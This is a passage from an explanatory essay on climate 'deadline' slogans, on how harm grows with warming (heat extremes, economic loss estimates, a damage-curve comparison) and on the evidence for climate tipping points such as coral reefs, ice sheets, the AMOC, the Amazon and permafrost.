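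If the slogan meant that the world had 12 years to act, it understated the urgency. Halving emissions by 2030 required starting immediately, and even then the pathways gave only a one-in-two to two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5°C. Missing the 2030 milestone also would not mean that it was too late to act. Allen's estimate of 2040 now looks about ten years too late, but this part of the objection doesn't depend on it.

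Allen also explained that scientists hesitate to say such things in public because people who want to dismiss climate change altogether seize on any criticism of an environmental slogan. He cited a colleague's 11-year-old as a reason to speak anyway. She had come home in tears after hearing that civilisation might not survive long enough for her to have children.

### Danger, degrees, tonnes and time

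The fullest criticism came in August 2019 from Shinichiro Asayama, Rob Bellamy, Oliver Geden, Warren Pearce and Mike Hulme, who study climate politics and how people use climate science. They called the trend "deadline-ism" and explained it as the latest in a series of translations.

Governments turned the 1992 aim of preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate into a temperature limit, and scientists converted that limit into tonnes of CO2. Dividing the tonnes by yearly emissions then gave how long the budget would last at that rate. Asayama and colleagues see the appeal of this conversion, because people grasp running out of time more easily than a gigatonne or half a degree of global warming.

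The date depends on an assumption about future emissions as well as the earlier choices of how much harm and risk to accept, but on placards it looked like a fact about nature.

Asayama and colleagues expected deadlines to have several bad consequences, one being that governments would move a deadline instead of meeting it. For example, governments could allow an overshoot and count the budget from when temperatures return to 1.5°C, decades after first passing it. The 2018 pathways already gave them ample scope to do this. All the pathways with limited or no overshoot included removing between 100 and 1,000 Gt of CO2 during this century, and the upper figure is larger than the whole remaining budget at the time.

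Another way to gain time is solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance with particles in the upper atmosphere. It could keep warming below 1.5°C while emissions continued, but somebody would later have to remove the extra CO2 or keep up the cooling indefinitely. Asayama and colleagues compare this to taking out a loan. They cite psychological research in which people who are short of time or money focus on the pressing need and borrow without properly weighing the consequences. That research studied individuals, so applying it to governments is a guess.

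They also worried about emergency politics, because an appeal to act before it is too late doesn't specify the action, so someone could use it to justify geoengineering or authoritarian rule. Wilson and Orlove (2019), in *What do we mean when we say climate change is urgent?*, were more cautious. They reviewed related research and concluded that time pressure changes how much information decision makers use and which options they consider, including geoengineering. But they expected the size and even the direction of these effects to vary between people and organisations.

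Asayama and colleagues considered a loss of trust the more fundamental danger. A countdown suggests sudden disaster at the deadline, but the effects of climate change are more likely to be intermittent and gradual, so an uneventful 2030 could make the science look like a false alarm. Future Earth's *What Is To Be Done about Doomsday?* (2019) cites a *Scientific American* article that raised the same concern, predicting that sceptics would use the 12-year frame to attack climate science if the world got near 2030 more or less safely. People who took the slogan to mean sudden collapse are the most likely to lose trust, since anyone who understood it as a milestone for cutting emissions would have no reason to feel deceived.

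Finally, a single date can become the only measure of success. Governments may then favour whatever policy meets it and pay less attention to whether that policy is fair or can last. This could happen with land use. Some of the 2018 pathways converted up to 6 million square kilometres of land to energy crops by 2050, and Allen and colleagues warned that changes on this scale would make it very hard to manage competing demands on land for food, settlements and wildlife.

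Asayama and colleagues called deadline-ism "both ineffectual and self-defeating" and urged the IPCC to challenge the 2030 deadline openly. This verdict is stronger than their evidence supports. Their short commentary sets out possible mechanisms but does not measure how the slogan affected governments or public trust. They also cite the youth climate movement as evidence that deadline talk helped create a sense of urgency, which is hard to reconcile with "ineffectual". Their account of how the date came about is much better supported than their predictions.

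Deadline language was still in use in April 2022, when news coverage of the IPCC's new report on cutting emissions focused on the message that it was "now or never", according to Climate Foresight's *Global media reactions to the IPCC’s mitigation report*.

### The case for dates

A date can be useful even if it doesn't mark a physical threshold. Climate scientist Daniel Swain said that no scientist claims there is a "magical threshold" that decides whether the climate stays habitable (UCLA, *Daniel Swain in InsideClimate News*). He still considered the 2030 target useful because it shows how much depends on the decisions of the coming decade.

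Dates also let people hold governments to account. A minister who promises net zero by 2050 leaves successors to deliver it, but a 2030 target comes soon enough for voters to compare it with the record. The 2018 report put global CO2 emissions at 42 Gt a year, and in 2025 they were still about 42 Gt. More than half of the 12 years had passed, and the world was clearly not on a path to cut emissions by 45%. That failure would have been much easier to deny if the goal had been to reduce emissions "as fast as possible".

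A date works best when it is set for a specific cut by a specific government. The phrase "12 years to limit catastrophe" specifies neither the cut nor the government, so a government could repeat it, or declare an emergency, without promising anything that voters could check. The 45% milestone specifies the cut, but it is a global average, so it leaves open which countries should make it.

The other defence is that delay makes a limit harder to meet. In 2018, the straight-line calculation using the IPCC's even-odds budget of 580 Gt required emissions to fall by about 1.5 Gt a year. By 2026 the required cut was 6.8 Gt a year, more than four times as much, although part of the increase comes from revisions to the budget. Faster cuts tend to be more expensive. In the models the IPCC assessed, the cost of avoiding one more tonne of CO2 was three to four times higher on 1.5°C pathways than on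 pathways that only kept warming below 2°C. The report did not assess the total cost to the economy because too few studies existed.

Allen made the same point by treating emissions as a debt. If the world is to preserve warm-water corals or Arctic ice, somebody will have to remove the CO2 that it fails to cut, and Allen estimated in 2019 that this would cost £150 to £500 a tonne. At £200 a tonne, each year's 40 Gt of emissions adds £8 trillion to the debt, roughly what the world was then spending on energy in a year. Since every tonne adds to the debt, there is a reason to cut emissions immediately, even without a deadline such as 2030.

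## Whether harm grows by degrees or jumps at a limit

A deadline based on 1.5°C would make most sense if harm jumped at that temperature. Kopp and colleagues suggest that if scientists knew that sustained warming above exactly 1.50°C would doom the polar ice sheets and the world's coral reefs, it might be worth going to great lengths to stop at 1.49°C, perhaps even using solar geoengineering. But the thresholds that researchers have proposed are too uncertain to justify emergency measures at any particular temperature.

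The alternative is that each further fraction of a degree adds some harm. Mann (2023), a geophysicist at the University of Pennsylvania, writes that climate change "isn't a cliff that we go off" at 1.5°C and compares it to a dangerous highway with a series of exits. The earliest exit is best, but a driver who misses the one at 1.5°C should still take the one at 2°C and not wait for 2.5°C. Mike Hulme, a critic of "deadline-ism", told Grist that there is "no cliff edge" at any of these temperatures. Rogelj, a coauthor of the yearly carbon budget updates, says that every fraction of a degree brings more harm, "whether 1.4, 1.5, or 1.6°C". Hayley Fowler and Richard Betts write in POST's *Understanding the 1.5°C global warming level*, a briefing for the UK Parliament, that 1.5°C is not "a precise boundary between safe and dangerous climates".

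Harm does not suddenly jump at 1.5°C, but that does not make 1.5°C safe. The climate scientist Kevin Anderson told Canadian members of parliament that it is "not a safe threshold", especially for people in poorer places, according to openparliament.ca. Gradual harm could also accelerate, with each fraction of a degree doing more damage than the one before.

### Heat, sea level and species

Extreme heat gives some of the clearest evidence. The IPCC looked at heat over land that occurred, on average, once in 10 years or once in 50 years between 1850 and 1900. It estimated how often the same heat would occur in a warmer world, and how much hotter the once-in-10-years event would become (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021, in *Climate Change 2021*).

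| Global warming | Once-in-10-years heat: times per decade | Extra heat in that event | Once-in-50-years heat: times per 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 2.8 | 1.2°C | 4.8 |
| 1.5°C | 4.1 | 1.9°C | 8.6 |
| 2°C | 5.6 | 2.6°C | 13.9 |
| 4°C | 9.4 | 5.1°C | 39.2 |

The table shows no jump at 1.5°C. Warming from 1°C to 1.5°C adds 1.3 very hot years per decade, and warming from 1.5°C to 2°C adds 1.5. Each of these steps also makes the hot event itself 0.7°C hotter. The rarer heat in the last column becomes more frequent at an increasing rate as warming continues. The once-in-10-years column levels off near the top only because it counts hot years per decade, which can't exceed ten.

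The IPCC's 2018 special report projected that sea level in 2100 would be about 10 centimetres lower with 1.5°C of warming than with 2°C. This would expose up to 10 million fewer people to the associated risks if nobody adapted. At 1.5°C, up to several hundred million fewer people would also be both exposed to climate risks and susceptible to poverty by 2050.

Mann cites IPCC estimates that as many as 14% of species could be lost at 1.5°C, 18% at 2°C, 29% at 3°C, 39% at 4°C and 48% at 5°C. These upper estimates rise by 8 to 11 percentage points per degree, which is nearly a straight line. Other measures rise more steeply. In the 2018 report, the share of insect species that lose more than half of their suitable range triples between 1.5°C and 2°C, from 6% to 18%, while the share of vertebrates doubles from 4% to 8%. Harm can therefore grow quickly between 1.5°C and 2°C without a sudden jump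 at either temperature.

### What warming costs the economy

Economists usually express climate damage as a loss of GDP per person compared with a world that stops warming or never warmed. With a 5% loss by 2100, people would probably still be richer than they are today, because the economy would have grown a great deal by then.

Estimates of the economic losses from warming vary widely. MIT's *How much will climate change affect the world economy?* (2026) divides them into two groups. Structural models add up particular effects, such as lower crop yields and less productive workers. At 3°C of warming, they estimate losses of less than 1% to 5%, though one of them allows for a gain of up to 3%. Statistical models measure how past weather has affected economic growth and extend the pattern to a hotter climate. They estimate losses of 10% to more than 50% at 3°C.

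Structural models leave out effects that nobody knows how to price, such as mass migration after a famine. Statistical models may instead overstate the harm, because people adapt better to a lasting change than to one bad year. A single heatwave can ruin a harvest, but farmers switch crops if the heat keeps returning.

In its worst case, a newer structural model projects a loss above MIT's range for that group. Baptista, Costa and Unsal (2026), in *Measuring the macroeconomic cost of climate change from the ground up*, simulated heat, floods, crop conditions and sea-level rise in 927 regions linked by trade, migration and supply chains. They project a global loss of 6.3% by 2100 under current policies. Under high emissions the loss is 18%, even though the model lets people and trade move away from the worst-hit places.

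*The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig 2024, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2026) gives the largest estimate. Earlier statistical studies compared each country's growth with its own temperature and typically found that a lasting 1°C of warming lowers GDP by 1% to 3%. Bilal and Känzig used the average temperature of the whole planet, which is more closely associated with droughts, storms and other extremes, and found a loss of more than 20% per degree. If warming reaches 3°C by 2100, they expect GDP per person to be 53% lower than without further warming, with an error range of 29% to 77%.

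There is only one global temperature record, so anything else that affected the whole world economy in a hot year could distort this method's result. Bilal and Känzig tried to rule this out by controlling for recessions, commodity prices and interest rates, and their estimate held up. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues, 2025) still left the study out of its comparison, partly because such distortions are harder to control for in this kind of analysis.

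Kopits and colleagues, most of them economists at the US Environmental Protection Agency, ran several other statistical models with the same climate and population projections. The range of losses narrowed to between 0.4% and 3.4% of US GDP by the end of the century. The projected loss depends heavily on whether a hot year slows growth permanently. If warming cut yearly growth from 2% to 1.5% for 75 years, the economy would end up 31% smaller than without warming. If it lowered output by 0.5% once and growth then returned to 2%, the loss would stay at 0.5%. Recent studies increasingly find an effect that lasts for some years and then fades. Kopits and colleagues show that the projected loss falls dramatically if the effects are even slightly less than permanent.

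In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz and two colleagues at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) estimated in a prominent *Nature* paper that climate change would cost $38 trillion a year by 2049. They retracted the paper on 3 December 2025 (PIK, *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change*, 2025). According to Retraction Watch (2025), critics had found anomalies in the data for Uzbekistan, and removing it brought the results close to earlier estimates. Another critic, Christof Schötz, argued that the paper understated its uncertainty so much that the results weren't statistically significant. A revised version lowered the expected loss of income after 26 years from 19% to 17% and widened the margin of error, but Schötz said this did not resolve the problem.

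By then, a network of central banks and financial supervisors had based its updated climate scenarios on the retracted paper, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*. The paper was also the source of the figure above 50% in MIT's range. *Reconsidering the macroeconomic damage of severe warming* (Neal, Newell and Pitman, 2025) used the retracted paper's method as one of its three models, but with national instead of regional data. It found that adding global weather to such models raises the average loss under very high emissions from about 11% to about 40%. Kamiar Mohaddes and Mehdi Raissi estimated in 2025 that losses could reach up to 24% under very high emissions, according to Eos.

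| Estimate | What it assumes | Loss of GDP by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Kopits and colleagues | United States only, range of emissions | 0.4% to 3.4% |
| Baptista and colleagues | Current policies | 6.3% |
| Baptista and colleagues | High emissions | 18% |
| Mohaddes and Raissi, reported by Eos | Very high emissions | up to 24% |
| Neal and colleagues | Very high compared with low emissions | about 40% |
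| Bilal and Känzig | 3°C of warming by 2100 | 53% |

These studies use different scenarios, baselines and methods, so their figures are only roughly comparable. More data may not bring them closer together. In *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, Curtin and Burgess (2026) argue that temperature's effect on an economy varies so much between places and over time that no statistical model can determine it without strong assumptions, though they don't conclude that emissions are harmless.

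None of the estimates contains a jump at 1.5°C, but this is weak evidence against one. Statistical models of this kind fit a smooth curve to past weather and extend it to temperatures the world economy has never experienced, so they would miss a jump that begins just beyond the past range. The physical evidence on heat is a better reason to think that harm rises gradually.

### What avoiding a year of emissions is worth

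The value of avoiding a year of emissions (42 Gt of CO2, or about 0.02°C of warming) depends on how damage rises with warming, whether gradually or with a jump at a limit. The same patterns appear in arguments about effort on AI risk.

Suppose that warming of 3°C does 100 units of damage. If damage is linear, it grows in proportion to warming, so every 0.02°C costs the same. If damage is quadratic, it grows with the square of warming:

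damage = 100 × (warming ÷ 3)²

Twice the warming then does four times the damage. If damage comes in a single step at 1.5°C, there is none below the limit, and all 100 units occur when warming crosses it. The table shows the damage avoided by preventing one year of emissions at three points.

| Warming prevented | Linear | Quadratic | Step at 1.5°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40°C to 1.42°C | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0 |
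| 1.49°C to 1.51°C | 0.67 | 0.67 | 100 |
| 2.50°C to 2.52°C | 0.67 | 1.12 | 0 |

On the quadratic curve, avoiding a year of emissions prevents about 1.8 times as much harm at 2.5°C as at 1.4°C. If harm instead jumps at 1.5°C, avoiding a year of emissions prevents all of that harm in the year warming would otherwise cross the limit, and none afterwards. Someone who believes in the step should therefore stop cutting emissions once warming has passed 1.5°C, while someone who believes in the quadratic curve should try harder to cut them.

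When the temperature that triggers a jump in damage is uncertain, expected damage rises more gradually with warming. If the 100 units of damage were equally likely to be triggered at any temperature between 1.5°C and 2.5°C, each 0.02°C of warming in that range, the amount a year of emissions adds, would have a 2% chance of triggering them. Avoiding a year of emissions would then prevent 2 units of damage on average, anywhere in the range. An unknown threshold is therefore a reason to stop emissions as early as possible, but it doesn't set a specific deadline.

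In practice, the steepness of the curve matters more than whether it is linear or quadratic. Economists express steepness as the social cost of carbon, the total damage from one extra tonne of CO2. MIT gives a range from $10 or less to several thousand dollars, and US governments have used figures from $1 to $190. A year of emissions does about $420 billion of damage at $10 a tonne, $8 trillion at $190, and $50 trillion at the $1,200 that Bilal and Känzig estimate. Part of this spread comes from how much weight economists give to people in the future, which is a value judgment.

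A smooth damage curve can also justify a temperature limit. Neal and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve to their results and put it into DICE, a model that weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the damage avoided. The best level of warming in 2100 is about 2.7°C with DICE's usual damage curve, but about 1.7°C with their steeper one, which is within the range of the Paris goals. The exact figure is unreliable because it rests on three models that disagree widely, one of which follows the retracted paper. But the exercise shows how a limit can be justified without a sudden jump in harm at that point.

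### Local limits

Harm can rise smoothly worldwide even when it jumps suddenly in many individual places. A sea wall holds until the water rises above it, and an insurer may raise its prices for years and then leave a region. Kopp and colleagues list both, along with heat that people cannot bear, among the thresholds at which a way of coping stops working.

The IPCC calls a limit to adaptation "hard" when no available action could prevent intolerable harm, and "soft" when a solution exists but people can't yet use it, for example because they can't afford it. In 2022 it concluded that a shortage of fresh water could become a hard limit above 1.5°C for small islands and regions that depend on melting snow and glaciers. Poor communities reach soft limits earlier than rich ones facing the same weather.

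If 1,000 coastal towns had defences that failed at different levels of warming, spread evenly between 1°C and 3°C, the harm to each town would jump at one temperature, but the number of flooded towns worldwide would rise steadily, by about ten for every 0.02°C. The small island states could therefore be right that 1.5°C is a matter of survival for them, even if nothing abrupt happens to the world at that temperature. Global GDP is a poor guide to such losses, because a small island's economy could disappear without noticeably changing it. Baptista and colleagues project a GDP loss of 3.1% by 2100 under current policies for the mostly rich members of the OECD, about half the global figure.

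Coral reefs are a larger example. In Knowable Magazine's *The world has veered way off-target of its climate goals*, the climate researcher Andy Reisinger says there is good evidence for a critical threshold beyond which most tropical reefs are no longer viable. Reisinger thinks widespread, healthy reefs will very likely stop functioning at 1.7°C, though corals could survive in small pockets. The 2018 IPCC report projected that reefs would decline by 70% to 90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C. Someone who cared only about reefs would gain a lot from stopping warming at 1.5°C, but almost nothing from stopping it at 2.5°C instead of 3°C.

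On a planetary scale, tipping points are the main exception to the gradual growth of harm. The world could reach up to eight of them below 2°C of warming, according to PIK's *Global warming must peak below 2°C to limit tipping point risks* (2026).

Even without a threshold, damage may grow faster than warming. Cummings (2026) quotes an assessment that 2.7°C would be roughly double the warming so far, and that the second half would have "much greater" impacts than the first. If damage rose with the square of warming, the second half would do three times as much damage as the first. The speed of warming matters too. Kopp and colleagues point out that several metres of sea-level rise would be far less disruptive over many centuries than over one or two, because people would have time to move and rebuild.

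### The cost of delay

Even if harm grows by degrees, time matters because the warming from CO2 is so hard to reverse. The Weekly Sift's 2018 blog post *The Media is Failing Us on Climate Change* cites estimates that the ocean and land absorb about half of a pulse of CO2 within 50 years, while a fifth of the pulse stays in the air for tens of thousands of years or longer. Once emissions reached net zero, the world would stay about as hot as it was by then.

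Cooling the planet again would take far longer than warming it did. Reisinger says that five years of current emissions add 0.1°C of warming, and that reversing it would require removing about 220 Gt of CO2. Tree planting around the world now removes about 2 Gt a year. At that rate, the removal would take more than a century, even with no further emissions.

Removing carbon late also leaves people with the damage done in the meantime. In a 2026 study reported by Nature Asia, Marshall Burke and colleagues calculated that taking one long-haul flight a year over the past decade leads to about $25,000 of future damage by 2100. They found that carbon removal is an effective remedy only if it happens at the time of the emission.

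Fossil fuel infrastructure adds another kind of delay, because a company that opens a coal mine or builds a pipeline expects to use it for decades. Mann wrote in 2023 that a handful of companies were planning projects that would produce about 200 billion barrels of oil and gas, which would emit as much as China does in a decade. Governments can close such projects early, but someone then bears the loss. Before construction starts, avoiding the emissions only requires choosing an alternative. The day a company commits its money is therefore a real deadline for stopping that project cheaply, although it isn't tied to a global temperature.

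Delay can do more harm the longer it lasts without action ever reaching an expiry date. If prompt cuts would hold warming to 1.8°C and every five years of delay adds 0.1°C, then on the quadratic curve a ten-year delay would raise the peak to 2.0°C and add 8.4 units of damage. A second ten-year delay would add 9.3 units, and a third would add 10.2. Each decade of waiting adds more damage than the last, so ending the delay is always worthwhile. If action had an expiry date, waiting beyond it would add no damage, because there would be nothing left to save.

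Particular goals can still become unreachable. Staying below 1.5°C without overshoot may soon be impossible, and Reisinger thinks that if warming passes 2°C, returning to 1.5°C within a reasonable time will be impossible too. Missing either goal would not reduce the benefit of preventing further warming. Reisinger rejects the idea that missing 1.5°C allows a more relaxed policy: "The urgency has not decreased. It has increased." This is true if harm grows with the square of warming, because avoiding a year of emissions then prevents more harm in a hotter world. If harm grew in proportion to warming, the urgency would stay the same, and it would fall only if most of the harm came at 1.5°C.

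## What is known about climate tipping points

Tipping points, the thresholds beyond which a natural system reorganises itself, are the main reason to think that harm could increase abruptly on a planetary scale. Tipping elements are the large parts of the Earth system that may have such a threshold. There is good evidence that several can tip, but how much warming it would take is far less certain, and one estimate spans more than six degrees.

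### How a system tips

Tipping depends on feedback. When ice melts in Greenland, the surface of the ice sheet sinks to a lower altitude, where the air is warmer, so it melts faster. This feedback creates a tipping point only if the melting sustains itself, which requires each tonne of melting to cause at least one more. If each tonne caused only another half a tonne, which caused another quarter, the total would approach two tonnes and the melting would stop. Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022) use this condition in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* to separate tipping from ordinary amplification, and note that most feedbacks never meet it.

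Two physicists at Utrecht University, Börner and Dijkstra, in *To tip or not to tip*, use a toy model that shows where the threshold comes from. In its simplest version, let x be the amount of ice on an island and F the push from warming. The ice then changes at this rate:

−x × [(x − 2)² + F − 1]

The ice stops changing when this expression is zero. With no push (F = 0), that happens at sizes 3, 1 and 0. An ice sheet of size 3 is stable, because it grows back if it loses a little ice. Bare ground (size 0) is stable too. Size 1 is a dividing line, since an ice sheet between 1 and 3 grows towards 3 and one smaller than 1 shrinks to nothing.

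| Push from warming (F) | Size of the stable ice sheet | Dividing line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.1 | none | none |

As the push grows, the stable ice sheet shrinks and the dividing line rises. At F = 1 they meet, and then both disappear. Mathematicians call this a fold. Past the fold, the only stable state is bare ground. The ice sheet loses a third of its ice before the fold, and a slightly stronger push then removes the rest.

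Suppose the push now returns to zero. An ice sheet of size 3 would be stable again, but hardly any ice is left, and any amount below 1 melts away. In this model the ice regrows only if F falls below −3, so restoring it takes a much larger change than destroying it did. This is called hysteresis. Greenland appears to behave similarly. According to Armstrong McKay and colleagues, ice spreads over the whole island only if warming is below about 0.3°C to 0.5°C, but an existing ice sheet can survive more warming than that.

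A system can also tip before it reaches the fold. At F = 0 the stable ice sheet is 2 units above the dividing line, but at F = 0.9 the gap is only 0.6, so a run of unusually hot years could move the ice sheet across. A fast change can also tip a system early. In one version of their model, Börner and Dijkstra raised the push to 0.7, well short of the fold. The system tipped when the rise took a seventh of the simulation, but not when it took a fifth.

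### Self-amplifying, abrupt and irreversible

Many climate examples of tipping points have only some of the traits that people often assume go together: being self-amplifying, abrupt and irreversible. The loss of an ice sheet is self-amplifying and practically irreversible, but it takes centuries or millennia. Most researchers no longer think Arctic summer sea ice has a tipping point, although it was the first climate tipping point that scientists proposed and the ice has shrunk quickly since the 1970s. They changed their view because the ice shrinks in proportion to total CO2 emissions, and the loss would probably stop if warming stopped.

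A change can also be abrupt or hard to reverse without tipping. A sudden push can cause a sudden response in a system that has no threshold. A slow system lags behind when the push is reversed, which can look like hysteresis. For these reasons, Börner and Dijkstra argue that neither abruptness nor irreversibility should define tipping. They define a tipping event as a lasting, disproportionate change driven by a self-amplifying feedback. Armstrong McKay and colleagues also leave abruptness out of their definition, and count changes that take up to about 10,000 years.

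These distinctions affect what "too late" means. When a reef tips, divers can see the damage within a few years. An ice sheet's loss could become unavoidable without anyone noticing, and most of the flooding would come centuries later.

### The evidence for each element

In 2022, Armstrong McKay and colleagues reviewed evidence from past climates, observations and models, and listed 16 tipping elements. Warming was then about 1.1°C, already within the uncertainty range for the tipping thresholds of five of them. They judged that six would become likely to tip between 1.5°C and 2°C.

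The University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, by 160 researchers, updated this evidence. Its review of individual elements, *Status of Earth system tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Buxton and colleagues, 2025), rates confidence that each element can tip under plausible future conditions. A "high" rating therefore doesn't mean that the element will probably tip, or that anyone knows its threshold. The table combines the two assessments.

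| Element | Threshold range | Central estimate | Time to unfold | Confidence that it can tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-water corals | 1.0°C to 1.5°C | 1.2°C | Years to decades | High |
| Greenland ice sheet | 0.8°C to 3.4°C | 1.5°C | 1,000 to 15,000 years | High |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1°C to 3°C | Between 1.5°C and 2°C | Centuries or longer | High |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 1.4°C to 8.0°C | Not settled | Decades to centuries | Medium |
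| Amazon rainforest | 1.5°C to 6°C | 3.5°C, but less with deforestation | Decades to centuries | High for small areas, medium for regions, low for the whole forest |
| Permafrost | No single threshold | None | Centuries | Medium for regions, but probably not globally |

### Warm-water corals

Reef-building corals depend on algae that live inside them. In a marine heatwave, the corals expel the algae and turn white, which is called bleaching. Most corals recover if they have enough time before the next heatwave. If too many die, seaweed and other algae can take over the reef and keep corals from returning, even if the water cools again. Each reef tips separately, so the threshold for corals worldwide is the warming at which reefs in many regions tip at about the same time.

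The worst global bleaching event on record began in 2023. By April 2025, 84% of the world's reefs had experienced enough heat to cause bleaching, compared with 66% in the previous event, from 2014 to 2017. In October 2025 the University of Exeter's report said that warm-water reefs "are crossing their thermal tipping point". Some of the coverage was more definite. Science News' *Coral collapse signals Earth's first climate tipping point* said the planet had "officially passed" its first tipping point, and Science Media Centre Spain titled its piece *Warm-water coral reefs pass their point of no return* (2025).

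The coral specialists behind the announcement, McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta (2025), were more careful in *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A*. They explain that warming has passed the central estimate of 1.2°C, but add: "We're not saying everything is now lost. It's a process." They also acknowledge that warming was already above 1.2°C when the previous edition of the report came out in 2023. They made the claim in 2025 because of the bleaching since then, the heat of 2024, and greater certainty that warming would soon pass 1.5°C. The announcement therefore marks a change in their judgment rather than a particular event in 2025 that tipped the reefs.

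Warming can also pass a central estimate without passing the true threshold, which is about as likely to be above the estimate as below it. Planetary Security Initiative's *Report by the University of Exeter, Global Tipping Points October 2025* (2025) gives a greater than 99% chance of losing functioning reefs if warming stabilises at 1.5°C. This figure follows from setting the top of the threshold range at 1.5°C, so it is only as reliable as the range.

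Some coral research casts doubt on the range. According to the 2025 review by Armstrong McKay and colleagues, Klein and colleagues found that most projections of coral decline don't properly quantify uncertainty, and that researchers disproportionately cite the methods that predict the most harm. In laboratory tests, Jury and Toonen found that many Indo-Pacific corals pass on enough heat tolerance to their offspring to adapt to roughly the warming that the Paris Agreement allows. Both studies appeared in 2024, so they challenge the projections behind the claim, not the 2025 announcement. Andy Reisinger estimates that healthy, widespread reefs will very likely stop functioning at 1.7°C, which is also above the range.

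Armstrong McKay and colleagues reply that nobody has confirmed the laboratory results on real reefs, which also suffer from pollution and overfishing. They kept the estimate of 1.2°C because corals are already dying over large areas. Pep Canadell, who heads the Global Carbon Project, told Science Media Centre Spain that there was clear evidence of collapse in reefs, however people define a tipping point. The evidence for widespread decline is much stronger than the evidence for a global threshold at 1.2°C.

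### Greenland and West Antarctica

The Greenland ice sheet holds enough ice to raise sea level by about 7 metres. It partly collapsed during a warm period about 120,000 years ago, and may have collapsed more completely about 400,000 years ago, when the world was perhaps 2°C warmer than before industrialization. Such large losses after so little warming suggest that Greenland has a tipping point.

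Models give different thresholds. The 2022 assessment cites models with thresholds of 1.5°C, 1.6°C and 2.7°C, and another that showed no threshold for complete collapse, although some of its ice loss became irreversible at about 2°C to 2.5°C. In a more recent model, nearly all the ice melted only after warming reached 3.2°C to 3.4°C. The 2025 review therefore widened the range by raising its top from 3.0°C to 3.4°C.

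Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on rock below sea level that slopes downwards inland. As the edge of the ice retreats down this slope, it becomes thicker. Thicker ice flows into the ocean faster, which causes further retreat. A collapse would eventually raise sea level by 3 to 5 metres. Glaciers along the Amundsen Sea are already retreating. One modelling study found that this part of the ice sheet may have passed its tipping point, while another found that it had not.

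Armstrong McKay and colleagues now suspect that even 1°C of warming is too much for West Antarctica in the long run, and suggest 0.5°C as a precautionary limit. The world passed 0.5°C decades ago, before governments adopted the 1.5°C limit. But other new evidence, from three ice sheet models, suggests that West Antarctica is less vulnerable than some researchers had feared to tall ice cliffs collapsing one after another and speeding up ice loss.

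Emissions would still matter after an ice sheet crossed its threshold, because ice melts faster the further warming goes beyond that point. Greenland's ice sheet could take 10,000 years to melt, or as little as 1,000 in a much hotter world. In some models, ice loss from West Antarctica under high emissions raises sea level by as much as 4.4 metres by 2300. Cutting emissions could therefore give coastal cities many more centuries to adapt, even if it were too late to save the ice sheet.

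### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) is a system of currents that carries warm, salty water north. Near Greenland the water cools, becomes denser and sinks, then flows back south at depth. Rain and meltwater dilute the salt, which makes the water lighter and less likely to sink. The current then weakens and brings less salt north, so the water becomes lighter still. A collapse would bring much harsher winters to northwestern Europe and disrupt rainfall in the tropics.

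The AMOC has switched abruptly between strong and weak states in the distant past. Scientists disagree about whether it is weakening now. Several studies estimate a decline of about 15% over the past 50 years, but a 2025 reconstruction based on heat loss from the ocean surface found no decline in 60 years.

The 2022 assessment put the AMOC's threshold between 1.4°C and 8.0°C, with low confidence. The 2025 review calls it uncertain and dependent on the path of warming. In 2025, Baker and colleagues found that Southern Ocean winds kept some overturning going in climate models even under extreme warming. Other researchers replied that such a weak current looks much like what remains after a collapse. There is also evidence that the standard models make the AMOC too stable, so they could underestimate the risk.

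A single threshold may not exist. Kopp and colleagues point to a NASA climate model in which the AMOC collapsed in some runs but not in others, although greenhouse gases followed the same path in all of them. Random variation in sea ice southeast of Greenland determined which runs collapsed. If the real ocean behaves like this, scientists could use better measurements to narrow down the odds of a collapse at a given level of warming, but they could not find an exact temperature that causes it.

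Part of this system, the sinking of water in the seas south of Greenland, could shut down separately and sooner. The 2025 review gives a range of 1.1°C to 3.8°C of warming for this shutdown, which would take years to decades. It occurred abruptly in 24 of 57 climate models, at a median of about 1.5°C, though some of these shifts may not have been self-amplifying.

### The Amazon and permafrost

Trees in the Amazon return rain to the air, and the moisture falls again further inland. Losing trees in one place therefore dries the forest downwind. Gaps in the forest also let in grass and dry air, which make fires more likely, and the fires kill more trees.

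Deforestation lowers the amount of warming the Amazon can withstand. In modelling by Wunderling and colleagues, large-scale dieback occurred at 3.7°C to 4.0°C with no deforestation, but at 1.5°C to 1.9°C with 22% to 28% of the forest cleared. Partly because of this result, the 2025 review lowered the bottom of its range for the Amazon from 2°C to 1.5°C. Brazil and its neighbours could therefore move the threshold by more than two degrees through their own policies, and no global temperature limit takes this into account.

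Other models produce very different results. When researchers ran 12 of them to the year 2300, nine showed some dieback, but it began anywhere from 1.5°C to 10.2°C of warming and in different parts of the forest. In a short simulation with more realistic storms, rainfall depended less on trees than in other models. This is why confidence is high for small areas of the forest but low for the Amazon as a whole.

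Permafrost, or permanently frozen ground, holds more than 1,000 Gt of carbon in its top three metres. When ice-rich ground thaws, it can collapse into ponds and slumps that thaw the soil around them, so individual patches do tip. Because they tip at different temperatures, the total thaw rises roughly in line with warming. The 2022 assessment listed widespread abrupt thaw among the changes likely below 2°C, but the 2025 review finds no shared global threshold.

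Permafrost matters for the climate even without a global tipping point. In one set of simulations, it releases 1.1 to 2.6 Gt of CO2 a year, much less than the 42 Gt that people emit. By 2300, these emissions reduce the carbon budgets for 2°C and 3°C by 11% to 13%.

Tipping elements also affect each other. For example, meltwater from Greenland can weaken the AMOC. Armstrong McKay and colleagues assessed 20 such links and found that most of them make further tipping more likely. A few make it less likely, such as the link from the AMOC to the southern Amazon, which an AMOC collapse might help.

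### What the ranges do to a deadline

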